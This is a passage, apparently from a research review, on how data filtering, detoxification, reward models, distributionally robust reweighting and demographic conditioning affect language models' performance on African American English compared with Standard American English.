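Filters can also remove text about a group, which is a different problem from removing text by its members. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters, including C4's block list and the toxicity classifier used for Dolma. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the block list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they reviewed, but the sample deliberately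 included many cases where the automated systems disagreed. The study did not examine the sentences' dialect.

### Making models less toxic

Developers have also tried to make models less toxic after the main training. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on GPT-2, an early language model. One method trains the model further on inoffensive comments. Another, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it writes. GeDi combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on inoffensive text. The last generates several outputs and keeps the least toxic one, which leaves the model's perplexity unchanged.

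The researchers measured perplexity on inoffensive AAE tweets and on SAE versions of the same tweets. The first three methods raised perplexity on both, but far more on the AAE tweets. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity on the AAE tweets was about three times its perplexity on the SAE versions. With strong detoxification by GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high.

The gap in log loss grew from about 1.1 nats per token to 6.0. All of this growth comes from the model's shortfall, because the tweets and the tokeniser stayed the same. However, the size of the effect depends heavily on GeDi's setting. Xu and colleagues used a much weaker version for their main comparisons because the default made perplexity almost infinite.

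Output quality suffered too. Crowdworkers compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2, using 50 AAE and 50 SAE prompts. They chose GeDi's continuation as the more relevant one only half as often for AAE prompts as for SAE prompts.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the comments used to define toxicity. Annotators unfamiliar with AAE often label it as toxic, and many toxic comments are about minority groups. A classifier trained on these labels learns to associate AAE with toxicity, so using it to steer a model away from toxicity also steers the model away from AAE. Further training on the comments labelled non-toxic has a similar effect, because they contain little AAE, so the model partly forgets it.

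It is unclear whether newer detoxification methods still widen the gap. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) argues that a fair model must be able to predict text by people who use different dialects, but later evaluations often haven't measured this. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024) reports that detoxifying Mistral 7B raised its perplexity by only 0.07, but the test text came from Wikipedia, so the result doesn't show how detoxification affected the model's predictions of African American English (AAE).

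*Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) uses prompts in African American English (AAE) and reports less toxic and more fluent output than earlier methods. But it measures fluency by the perplexity of the text the model writes, not of text by AAE speakers. A model that answered every AAE prompt in fluent Standard American English could score well on this measure while predicting AAE badly.

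*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) offers some indirect evidence about safety training in more recent chat models. It compares the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version, using questions in AAE. The uncensored version was about 1% less accurate. If the safeguards had seriously damaged the model's understanding of AAE, removing them should have raised accuracy. The uncensored version also gave simpler explanations, with reading-ease scores 11% higher. The comparison covers only one small model, and removing safeguards from a finished model may not undo everything safety training changed.

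### What reward models favour

Many developers now use preference training to make models helpful and safe. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score the chosen replies higher. Developers then train the language model to write replies that score well. If the reward model scores AAE too low, this process could pass that bias on to the language model.

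In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used a program to convert the prompts and replies into AAE, and assumed that this did not change which reply was better. All 17 picked the better reply less often in AAE, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly picked a reply that refused to reveal a partner's phone PIN when the request was in SAE, but picked a reply that gave the number when the request was in AAE.

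Yang had ten reward models score the correct answer to each reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in SAE and once in AAE. On average, scores were higher with the SAE version for programming problems (by 0.43 points) and with the AAE version for logic (0.08) and planning (0.14). There was no significant difference for mathematics. Every model gave higher scores with SAE on some tasks and with AAE on others, and all the task effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

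Separating the tests by who or what produced the AAE makes the two studies look less contradictory. The table shows how many models had significantly higher average scores for each variety.

| Test | Source of the AAE | SAE higher | AAE higher | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mire: paired texts | Program | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire: replies to AAE prompts | Program | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire: paired texts, mostly tweets | People | 6 | 9 | 2 |
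| Yang: same answer, paired questions | People | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The reward models consistently preferred SAE only when the AAE was machine-converted. In an earlier evaluation of part of the conversion program, AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the naturalness of its output 3 out of 5, so the reward models may have been penalising awkward text. Mire and colleagues trust their converted texts more than the human-written ones, which were mostly tweets without prompts, unlike the text the reward models were trained to score. Human-written replies to human-written AAE prompts would avoid both problems.

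The tests also differ in how directly they bear on training. In the standard method, the ideal trained model gives reply y to prompt x a probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp[r(x, y) / β]

where π₀ is the model before preference training, r is the reward, and β controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Training therefore multiplies the odds of reply a over reply b by

exp([r(x, a) − r(x, b)] / β)

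Training is affected only by differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. Mire and colleagues measured such a difference when they compared AAE and SAE replies to an AAE prompt, and their result implies that training pushes the model to answer in SAE. Yang instead compared the rewards for the same reply to two prompts. If writing a question in AAE lowers the reward for every possible reply by the same amount, the differences between replies stay the same and training is unaffected. Yang's results would matter for training only if the dialect of the question changed which reply scored best.

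Yang also had the reward models score single words as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher on average than words found only in the SAE texts, such as "regardless". The two sets of words also differ in meaning, so this is weak evidence of a preference for a dialect.

Reward models may differ partly because developers build them on different language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models and found that they took on biases from the underlying language model. This fits some of Yang's results. Of two reward models of the same size from the developer Skywork, the one built on Qwen favoured SAE by 0.48 points, and the one built on Llama favoured AAE by 0.22. But the starting model's later training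 also matters. Of two reward models that the research institute Ai2 built on Llama 8B, the one built from the base model favoured SAE by 0.41, and the one built from the chat version favoured AAE by 0.19.

### Whether preference training widens the gap

A model that answers in SAE may still understand AAE, and some users may want answers in SAE. Mire and colleagues cite work by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE. Still, training a chat model to write only SAE would lower the probabilities it gives to AAE in its own replies, so its perplexity on AAE can rise even if its understanding does not get worse.

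*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six chat models on the openings of tweets in AAE, and all six favoured an SAE continuation over the AAE one. The preference was strongest for constructions such as "ain't nobody". The study did not compare these models with their base versions, so it doesn't show that later training was responsible. Spelling variation could also contribute. If an ideal model gave a 25% chance to one standard continuation and split the other 75% equally among five AAE spellings, each AAE spelling would have only a 15% chance. The model would then favour the SAE continuation over any single AAE spelling, despite giving AAE a 75% chance overall.

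*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compares how well models understand American, Indian and Nigerian English before and after later training. The test uses conversations between speakers of each variety, and the model must work out what a speaker is trying to convey. Base models from the Llama and Mistral families scored about 5% and 8%, with little difference between the varieties. Later training raised accuracy for all three, but Mistral-based models improved significantly more on American English. The paper concludes that this training created the disparity. However, the base models scored so close to zero that the test might not have detected an existing advantage for American English.

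For AAE, at least part of the gap is older than preference training, because Yang also found it in base models.

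## Training that gives more weight to the worst-served groups

Training a model to minimize average loss weights each group by the amount of text it supplied, so a group with little text has little influence on the model. Developers can change how much each group counts without collecting new text.

### From fixed weights to the worst group

The simplest method is upsampling, which means sampling a group's text at a higher rate than it occurs in the training data. Importance weighting instead multiplies the loss on that text. If African American English (AAE) makes up 1% of the training text, either sampling it ten times as often or multiplying its loss by ten makes it count about ten times as much relative to everything else.

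With either method, the developer must decide in advance how much extra weight a group needs. Equal weights don't guarantee equal results, because some groups' writing is harder to learn. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the weights during training instead. It minimises the loss on the worst case among a set of possible mixtures. In group DRO, the set contains every mixture of some known groups, and the objective is

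min over models θ of max over groups g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the mean loss on group g. A weighted average of losses can't exceed the largest of them, so the worst mixture is the one that consists entirely of the worst-served group. The same objective can therefore be written with weights q_g that are never negative and add up to 1:

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a practical way to solve this. Training starts with equal weights. At each step, the algorithm measures the groups' current losses and raises the weights of those with high losses:

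q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h)

It then changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the weighted loss, and repeats. The step size η controls how fast the group weights change. Suppose two groups have losses of 3.0 and 3.5 nats and η is 0.1. One update raises the second group's weight from 0.50 to 0.51. If the gap stayed the same, the weight would reach 0.73 after 20 updates and 0.99 after 100. The gap usually shrinks because the model improves on the group whose weight is growing, and the weights settle once the losses are equal. If one group's loss stays highest even when the model trains only on that group, that group ends up with all the weight.

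Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with average-loss training and with sampling every group equally often. The table gives accuracy on new examples, in percent.

| Task | Accuracy for | Average-loss training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| | Everyone | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| Blond or dark hair | Worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
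| | Everyone | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Relation between two sentences | Worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| | Everyone | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

Each group combines a correct answer with a clue that is usually reliable. For example, most waterbirds in the training pictures appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show one on land. As in the chest X-ray experiment, the correct answer partly defines the groups, so gains this large may not carry over to groups of writers. On the sentence task, which used the language model BERT, equal sampling lowered accuracy even for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling gave too much weight to the rarest group at the expense of the others.

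The advantage of group DRO depended largely on keeping the model from memorising its training data. With standard settings, the hair-colour model got at least 99.9% of the training pictures right in every group. On new pictures, group DRO and average-loss training had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%. When every training loss is close to zero, changing the groups' weights has almost no effect. Stopping training early or penalising large parameters restored the benefit.

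Memorisation is less of a problem in the main training of a large language model, which typically processes each text only once, as *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) points out. It becomes a problem again if developers repeat a small group's text many times.

### Protecting groups without labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training text, which developers rarely have. Hashimoto and colleagues developed a version that requires only a guess at the size of the smallest group worth protecting. It minimises the loss on the worst mixture within a distance of the training data large enough to include any group of that size.

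The distance between a mixture Q and the training distribution P is the chi-square divergence, which is the average of (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)² over texts x drawn from P. If a group wrote a share α of the training text, no text can be more than 1/α times as common in the group's writing as in the training text overall. Hashimoto and colleagues use this to show that a distance limit of (1/α − 1)² is large enough to include the group. For a group with a 10% share, that limit is 81. The same fact also shows that a smaller limit of 1/α − 1, or 9, is enough, so their version guards against more extreme mixtures than it needs to.

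The loss on the worst mixture has an equivalent form that is easier to minimise:

min over η of C √(mean of (loss − η)₊²) + η

Here η is a threshold, not a step size, and (loss − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The constant C is larger when the smallest protected group is smaller. Training on this objective gives no weight to examples whose loss is below the threshold and weights the others in proportion to their excess over it. With a threshold of 2 nats, messages with losses of 1, 3 and 5 nats have weights in the ratio 0 : 1 : 3.

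This method works best when losses differ much more between groups than within them. If a well-served group includes a few people whose writing has a very high loss, the method may give them the extra weight, because it can't distinguish them from a small, badly served group.

### How poor service can shrink a group

Hashimoto and colleagues also wanted to stop a minority from shrinking as badly served users leave. In their model of this feedback loop, each group's size changes as follows:

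users next round = users now × retention rate + new users

The retention rate falls as a group's loss rises. In the earlier example, where the right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, suppose the model minimises squared error and a fraction e^(−loss) of each group's users stay each round. Two groups of equal size have the same loss and could remain equal indefinitely. But if one becomes slightly larger, the model's answer moves towards that group's answer, the group's loss falls, and its lead grows by about 10% a round. Under absolute error, the model's answer jumps to the larger group's as soon as the sizes differ, so no pattern of retention can keep the groups balanced.

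A minority can shrink to a tiny share of users even if new members keep arriving. In the simulation where one group had almost vanished after 500 rounds, 1,000 people joined each group every round. The best model for the first group was right only half the time for the second, so half of the second group's users would leave each round. If nobody left the first group, it would reach about 500,000 users by the end, while the second would level off at 2,000, or 0.4% of the total.

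With chi-square DRO, the simulated groups stayed balanced and accuracy remained at about 80%. In a separate test, the method kept accuracy at about 75% for a group that made up 1% of the data.

The researchers then tested the method on an autocomplete system, using the tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had labelled as AAE-aligned or white-aligned. They trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 366,361 tweets. AAE-aligned tweets made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the total. For each share, they trained one model with average loss and another with DRO. They hired 1,000 crowd workers, who each retyped ten tweets from one of the two categories using one model's suggestions.

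For the minority's tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English (SAE) tweets.

Hashimoto and colleagues describe the workers as simulating users from each group. The workers copied assigned tweets, whatever variety they spoke, so the test doesn't show what AAE speakers would think of the system. "Retention" was the share of workers who said they would use the suggestions for their own writing, and nobody observed whether they did. "Satisfaction" was a rating of how happy they were with the paid task, not with the suggestions. Each model had 50 workers per category, so a retention rate of 0.7 in one category has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The researchers simulated long-run changes in user numbers by interpolating between the five shares of AAE-aligned tweets.

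The workers' comments suggest they valued good completions of slang more than those of common words, so the higher ratings may reflect which words improved as much as how far the overall loss fell. Bigram models also use only one word of context, which reveals little about the writer. A modern model can often infer the dialect from earlier text, so it may have less to gain from reweighting.

### Giving extra weight to whole topics

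Weighting larger categories of text can reduce the influence of odd individual sentences. Oren and colleagues did this with topic CVaR, the remedy they tested on mixtures of restaurant reviews and newswire. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction of cases. A clustering program first sorts the sentences into ten topics by the words they contain. Training then gives extra weight to the topics the model predicts worst.

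A cap limits how much weight any one topic can get. The most a topic can get is its share of the text divided by the cap parameter α, so if α is 0.2, the limit is five times its share. The algorithm ranks the topics from highest to lowest loss and gives each one as much weight as the cap allows, until the weights add up to 1. The table shows an example adapted from the paper.

| Topic | Average loss | Share of text | Maximum weight | Weight assigned |
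|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0 |

Topic 3 reaches its cap, topic 1 receives the remaining weight, and topic 2 receives none, although it makes up most of the text. In their experiments, Oren and colleagues made this less drastic by keeping each topic's weight to at least a tenth of its share. They also used running averages of the losses, which change less from step to step.

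When reviews made up 10% of the training text, topic CVaR reduced perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with average-loss training. This undid about half of the damage from diluting the reviews. A version that used each sentence's true source instead of the ten topics performed similarly. Perplexity also fell by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without topics, the method could give extra weight to any set of sentences, and perplexity exceeded 80. The worst-predicted sentences were often garbled, so the extra weight trained the model to predict garbled text. A poor choice of the cap parameter mattered less, raising perplexity by 2 to 3 points.

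Topic CVaR predicted typical review sentences about food and service better than average-loss training did, but it did worse on some review sentences about accidents and locations, which resemble news more closely. Similarly, giving a dialect more weight could improve predictions for its most typical writers but worsen them for people who mix it with another variety.

### Why unpredictable writing can take most of the weight

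Topic CVaR also needs its baseline, the entropy estimate that Oren and colleagues subtract from each topic's loss. Without it, training gave most of the weight to newswire, and the model did badly on reviews.

In a simple example, writers in group A choose between two equally likely words, and writers in group B choose among 40 different ones. If the model can't tell which group a writer belongs to, it must divide its probability between A's words and B's. For any pair of group weights, it does best by giving each group's words a total probability equal to that group's weight.

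| What training equalises | Weight of A | Weight of B | Perplexity for A | Perplexity for B | Shortfall for A (nats) | Shortfall for B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.05 | 0.95 | 42 | 42 | 3.04 | 0.05 |
| Log loss minus entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 | 80 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Even a perfect model would have a perplexity of 40 on group B's text and 2 on group A's. Group DRO on the raw loss gives A no extra weight until A's perplexity reaches 42. The groups end up with equal losses, but almost all of the avoidable loss is on A's text. If each group's entropy is first subtracted from its loss, B's perplexity ends up 20 times A's, but the model is equally far from the lowest possible loss for both groups.

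The choice matters for AAE and SAE because we don't know how much of the gap in loss between them comes from a difference in entropy. If informal spelling makes AAE inherently less predictable, group DRO on the raw loss would keep giving AAE more weight even after the shortfalls were equal.

Subtracting a baseline gives a group too little weight when the group has little text. A baseline model trained on too few examples predicts new text badly, so it overestimates the group's entropy. Subtracting this estimate makes the group look better served than it is.

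### From worst topics to training mixtures

Later research on large language models has mostly used reweighting to choose how much text to take from each source. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) applied group DRO to the Pile, a collection with 22 sources such as web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. The method first trains a small reference model on the usual mixture, then trains a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. Each source's weight depends on its excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, with negative differences on individual tokens counted as zero. The method then averages the weights over the proxy's whole training run and trains a much larger model on text sampled in those proportions.

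With small models of 280 million parameters, the method changed the mixture considerably.

| Source | Usual share | DoReMi's share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| English Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| PubMed Central articles | 10.7% | 0.5% |

A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture had lower perplexity on all 22 sources than one trained on the usual mixture, even on sources whose shares had fallen. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it reached the old model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. The Pile's creators had set the usual shares by rules of thumb, so there was room to improve on every source. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable sources need few examples, so a model can learn more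 from the sources in between.

The models trained directly with group DRO did less well. A proxy with 1 billion parameters was worse on every source than an ordinary model of the same size. The source weights from its training still produced a better mixture, though they emphasised a different collection of web pages. So DoReMi is evidence that DRO can help find a good mixture of sources, but not that training a language model directly with DRO makes it better.

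Xie and colleagues argue that methods like their DoReMi can reduce gaps between majority and minority groups, but they didn't test this. One reason to doubt that DoReMi would do so without changes is that reweighting a source can't change the balance of dialects within it. If web pages become five times as common in the training data, their African American English and Standard American English texts both become five times as common.

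Excess loss can also miss a group that both small models predict badly. Entropy cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, leaving approximately

excess loss on g ≈ KL(p_g || proxy) − KL(p_g || reference)

If both models have a shortfall of 0.9 nats on AAE, the excess is zero and AAE appears to need no extra weight. Oren and colleagues' baseline is less prone to this problem because they fit a separate model to each topic. A reference model trained only on the group's text might help, but there may be too little of that text to train a good one.

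More recent methods find a mixture in other ways. *CausalMix* (2026) compares its approach with several of them, including RegMix and ODM. RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures, then uses regression to predict which new mixture would work best. ODM and *TiKMiX* (2025) adjust the mixture during training. *TiKMiX* estimates how much each source would help on a set of validation tasks and rewards mixtures that improve the tasks evenly.

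This variety is partly due to the amount of computation involved. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* notes that adjusting weights directly may require going through much of the training text before the weights settle. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes most existing methods as approximations to a problem that takes too much computation to solve exactly.

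None of these methods treats a demographic group of writers as a source. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), for instance, uses categories such as web text, code, scientific articles and books. A developer could adapt many of the methods by adding held-out AAE text to the validation data, or by labelling the training text by dialect and treating each dialect as a source. Adding held-out text would be easier because only that text would need labels.

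*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) uses DRO to reduce stereotypes in BERT models during further training. It groups sentences by the demographic categories they mention, such as gender or religion, rather than by who wrote them. Hashimoto and colleagues' 2018 bigram test is still the closest to a test of DRO for language modelling with groups of writers, though its groups were estimated from neighbourhoods and words.

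### What reweighting costs

Reweighting usually makes the model worse for the majority, as in the two-word example. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, group DRO lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Group DRO minimizes only the highest group loss, so it may make the model much worse for the majority to make it slightly better for the worst-served group. Reweighting can sometimes avoid this trade-off, as DoReMi shows, but only when the original mixture left room to improve results for everyone.

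Scarce text is another limit. Deas and colleagues found that about 0.12% of the documents in Dolma carried an AAE label. In a training run as long as one pass over Dolma, raising that share to 1% without finding more text would mean using each AAE document about eight times, and raising it to 10% would mean using each one about 83 times. *TANDEM* (2026) warns that giving all sources equal weight can make a model overfit small sources, which it sees many times, and underfit large ones. A model that sees the same AAE documents many times may memorise them without learning to predict new writing in AAE.

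Sagawa and colleagues tried to correct for overfitting by adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the number of examples from the group and C is a constant. The added term is larger for smaller groups, so training gives them more weight than it would based on their training loss alone. On the bird pictures, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered overall accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The adjustment doesn't add any information about the small groups, however.

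Large weights also make training noisier. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples come from a small group, the rest come from a large one, and each group gets half the total weight. If individual losses vary equally in both groups, the estimate of the weighted loss is only as precise as one from 360 equally weighted examples. If only 10 of the 1,000 examples come from the small group, the equivalent number falls to about 40. Rolf and colleagues describe this extra variance as a drawback of importance weighting when a group is severely underrepresented.

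Noise is a particular problem for group DRO, which may give a group more weight when its loss has risen only by chance. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, studied this while training a small model to imitate three specialist models in mathematics, code and following instructions. With standard group DRO, the worst-performing area changed 52 times in 145 steps. Outside a temporary spike in the loss on code, the difference between the two worst areas was smaller than the noise in more than half of the steps. The spike raised code's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, where it stayed after code was no longer the worst area.

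Chen and colleagues reduced these problems by limiting the effect of unusual losses and making smaller changes when the evidence was weak. They also redefined the worst area as the one that had fallen furthest below its own best result. This avoids favouring areas that are inherently hard, but it wouldn't help a dialect that the model had never predicted well, because that dialect would have no good earlier result to fall below.

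Another remedy is to penalise weights that differ too much between groups. Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, tested this on a speech model that learned from four sets of targets, called codebooks, which they treated as groups. Without a penalty, at one step the worst codebook had all the weight, although its loss was only 0.04 nats above the next highest. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal weights are

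q_g ∝ exp(L_g / λ)

so small differences in loss produce small differences in weight. With losses between 3.41 and 3.58 nats, the four weights ranged from 0.23 to 0.28. The average word error rate across five languages was 8.9% with equal weights, 9.1% with unpenalised DRO and 8.4% with the best penalty. A stronger penalty also gives less protection to a group that really is badly served.

Outliers are harder to deal with, because spam, garbled text and mislabelled documents also have high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately add high-loss examples that the training procedure would treat as a minority group. Group labels reduce this risk only if they are accurate. Deas and colleagues found that many of the web texts wrongly labelled as AAE were lists of search terms, and upsampling those would teach a model to predict more such lists.

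Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that an efficient algorithm can keep the worst group's error within a constant factor of the best possible, plus a small allowance, even when some training labels are arbitrarily wrong. But the proof covers only a single artificial neuron and assumes that the true group of every example is known.

Collecting a better mixture of data can help more than reweighting a poor one. Rolf and colleagues compared the two approaches on photographs, book reviews, student records and census data, keeping the total number of training examples constant. Reweighting helped most when one group had very few examples, but even then it helped less than a well-chosen mixture. Reweighting had little effect on the student and census data, and it increased the error in predicting the star ratings of Goodreads reviews.

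## Giving the model information about the writer

Reweighting changes how much each group's habits influence a prediction, but the model still makes the same prediction for both groups when the earlier text is the same. Group conditioning gives the model information about the writer's group as an input, in training and in use, so its predictions can differ by group. In the two-word example, this served both groups better than equal weights did.

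An ideal model would gain little from a group label on a long text, because it could usually infer the group from the text itself. Real models aren't ideal, so only experiments can show how much a label helps them. If a label did help, that would mean some of the pooled model's loss was avoidable, but it wouldn't mean that pooling had harmed the group.

### Reddit users' age, gender, location and religion

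Welch and colleagues tested the idea in 2020, with models much smaller than today's. They searched Reddit comments for statements such as "I am 25 years old" and "I live in", and found 61,627 users who had revealed at least two of four attributes: age, gender, location and religion. They split ages at 30 and grouped places into six regions. They labeled any attribute a user had not stated as "unknown", including the locations of 83% of users and the ages of 53%. The researchers also read the relevant posts of 100 users and agreed with the automatic labels for 96% of ages, 94% of genders and locations, and 78% of religions.

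A neural language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and words with similar uses have similar vectors. Welch and colleagues tried two ways of making these vectors depend on the writer. One learned a single vector for each attribute value, such as "female" or "Canada", and added the writer's four vectors to every word:

word vector + gender vector + location vector + religion vector + age vector

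This shifts every word in the same way, so it can't represent a group that uses only one word differently from everyone else. The other method learned a matrix for each attribute value, with a separate vector for every word. The words closest to "health" included the video-game terms "regen" and "mana" in the young users' matrix, and "care" and "reform" in the older users' matrix.

The researchers learned these vectors from about 1.4 billion tokens of Reddit text. They then gave the vectors to an LSTM, a type of neural network common before today's models, and trained it on 50,000 posts.

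| Information given to the LSTM | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| General word vectors | 116.0 |
| General word vectors, five times as long | 115.8 |
| One vector per attribute value | 116.7 |
| Word matrices for religion | 110.9 |
| Word matrices for location | 109.7 |
| Word matrices for age | 109.4 |
| Word matrices for gender | 109.4 |
| Word matrices for all four | 107.7 |

The matrices lowered perplexity from 115.8 to 107.7, a drop of 0.07 nats per token in loss. The single vectors did not help. Longer general vectors made almost no difference, so extra parameters alone don't explain the gain.

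Part of the improvement may still come from something other than demographic information. Location helped almost as much as age, even though most users' locations were unknown and the location model used the same "unknown" matrix for all of those users. Having a second vector for each word might help regardless of what it represents. In a separate test on word associations, Welch and colleagues found that combining several general sets of word vectors worked better than using any one of them. Giving users random labels would have shown how much of the improvement depends on correct labels.

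### Which groups gained

Welch and colleagues conclude that demographic information can improve performance for all groups compared with "simply training on all data". As a test of this, the next table shows perplexity without and with the matrices for the larger sample and for 354 users who had revealed all four attributes.

| Group | Larger sample, without | Larger sample, with | 354 users, without | 354 users, with |
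|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 107.1 | 103.6 | 110.6 | 108.0 |
| Old | 115.1 | 111.1 | 114.0 | 112.0 |
| Age unknown | 112.3 | 108.6 | – | – |
| Female | 100.9 | 97.8 | 102.7 | 100.4 |
| Male | 113.5 | 109.2 | 115.2 | 112.6 |
| Gender unknown | 122.3 | 118.5 | – | – |
| Asia | 109.3 | 108.6 | 145.3 | 145.4 |
| Canada | 135.7 | 132.6 | 110.0 | 107.6 |
| Europe | 130.0 | 128.2 | 133.0 | 130.1 |
| Oceania | 111.0 | 108.7 | 114.8 | 112.8 |
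| UK | 115.3 | 113.5 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| USA | 108.5 | 105.7 | 108.1 | 105.1 |
| Location unknown | 111.0 | 107.1 | – | – |
| Atheist | 106.4 | 103.2 | 112.7 | 109.9 |
| Buddhist | 114.1 | 111.7 | 116.4 | 114.1 |
| Christian | 116.5 | 111.9 | 108.5 | 105.9 |
| Hindu | 122.4 | 115.6 | 158.1 | 159.5 |
| Muslim | 112.7 | 108.5 | 109.5 | 108.4 |
| Religion unknown | 122.3 | 109.1 | – | – |

The conclusion holds in the larger sample, where perplexity fell for every group. In the smaller sample of 354 users, it rose slightly for Hindu users and users in Asia, and stayed the same for users in the UK. These exceptions mean little, because some of the groups must contain very few people. Without demographic information, perplexity for users in Asia was 109.3 in one sample and 145.3 in the other, so perplexity depends far more on which users are in the sample than on whether the model is given their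 demographic information.

The table also suggests a smaller benefit than the headline result does. Every user in the larger sample is young, old or of unknown age, and perplexity fell by 3.3% to 3.5% in all three categories. The overall fall should be in the same range, but the headline result is a fall of 7.0%, from 115.8 to 107.7. The two results probably have different baselines, because overall perplexity can't be 115.8 if it is at most 115.1 in every age category.

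Text from smaller groups was not always harder to predict. Most users were male, yet women's text had lower perplexity. In the larger sample, text by Muslim users also had lower perplexity than text by Christian users, although there was much more text by Christians.

Giving the model more attributes did not always help either. In the word-association test, people gave the first word that came to mind after a prompt such as "cat", and the model had to find each group's popular answers. Adding location to age and gender lowered the score for the model's top answer from 0.198 to 0.176, but slightly raised the score for its top three.

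### Using a person's own earlier text

A model could instead adapt to the individual. Welch and colleagues tried this with 100 users who had written an average of 3.2 million tokens each. Perplexity fell from 63.94 with general word vectors to 61.80 with demographic matrices and 61.69 with a matrix for each user, so the demographic labels provided almost all the benefit of modelling each person separately. But the demographic matrices had more text to learn from than any one user's matrix did, so the result doesn't show that individual habits matter little.

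Group labels are also crude. In the position paper *Large Human Language Models*, Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) argue that people are more than their groups and that the boundaries between groups are often arbitrary. The Reddit labels, for example, group a 29-year-old with a 15-year-old as "young" but put a 31-year-old in a different group.

Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, compared individual and group information using Facebook posts. For individual information they used HaRT, a model based on GPT-2 that processes a person's posts in order, in blocks of 1,024 tokens. After each block it updates a vector called the user state:

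U_i = tanh(W_U U_{i−1} + W_H H_i)

Here U_{i−1} is the previous state, H_i is the model's internal representation of the latest block, and W_U and W_H are learned matrices. The new state then influences which earlier words the model uses when processing the next block. The state can carry over any information that helps prediction, including the writer's dialect, interests or mood.

The researchers also built GRIT, which adds group information to HaRT by training the user state to predict the person's age or their score for openness, a personality trait. GRIT therefore learns to infer age, whereas the Reddit experiment used age as an input.

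| Model | Information about the writer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 114.82 |
| GPT-2 trained further on social media | None | 36.39 |
| HaRT | Earlier text | 28.24 |
| GRIT, openness version | Earlier text and openness | 30.32 |
| GRIT, age version | Earlier text and age | 31.77 |

Using earlier text lowered the loss by 0.25 nats per token compared with the GPT-2 model trained on social media. Adding the group task then raised the loss by 0.07 nats when the attribute was openness and by 0.12 when it was age. (The paper says in one place that GRIT's perplexity is slightly lower than HaRT's, but the figures it reports for GRIT are higher.) GRIT may do worse because it divides its training between predicting words and predicting the attribute.

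HaRT's advantage may come from what individual writers repeat rather than from how their group writes. People return to the same topics and mention the same friends, so their earlier posts help a model predict those words. The perplexities are also averages over all writers, so they don't show whether earlier text helps the worst-served groups most.

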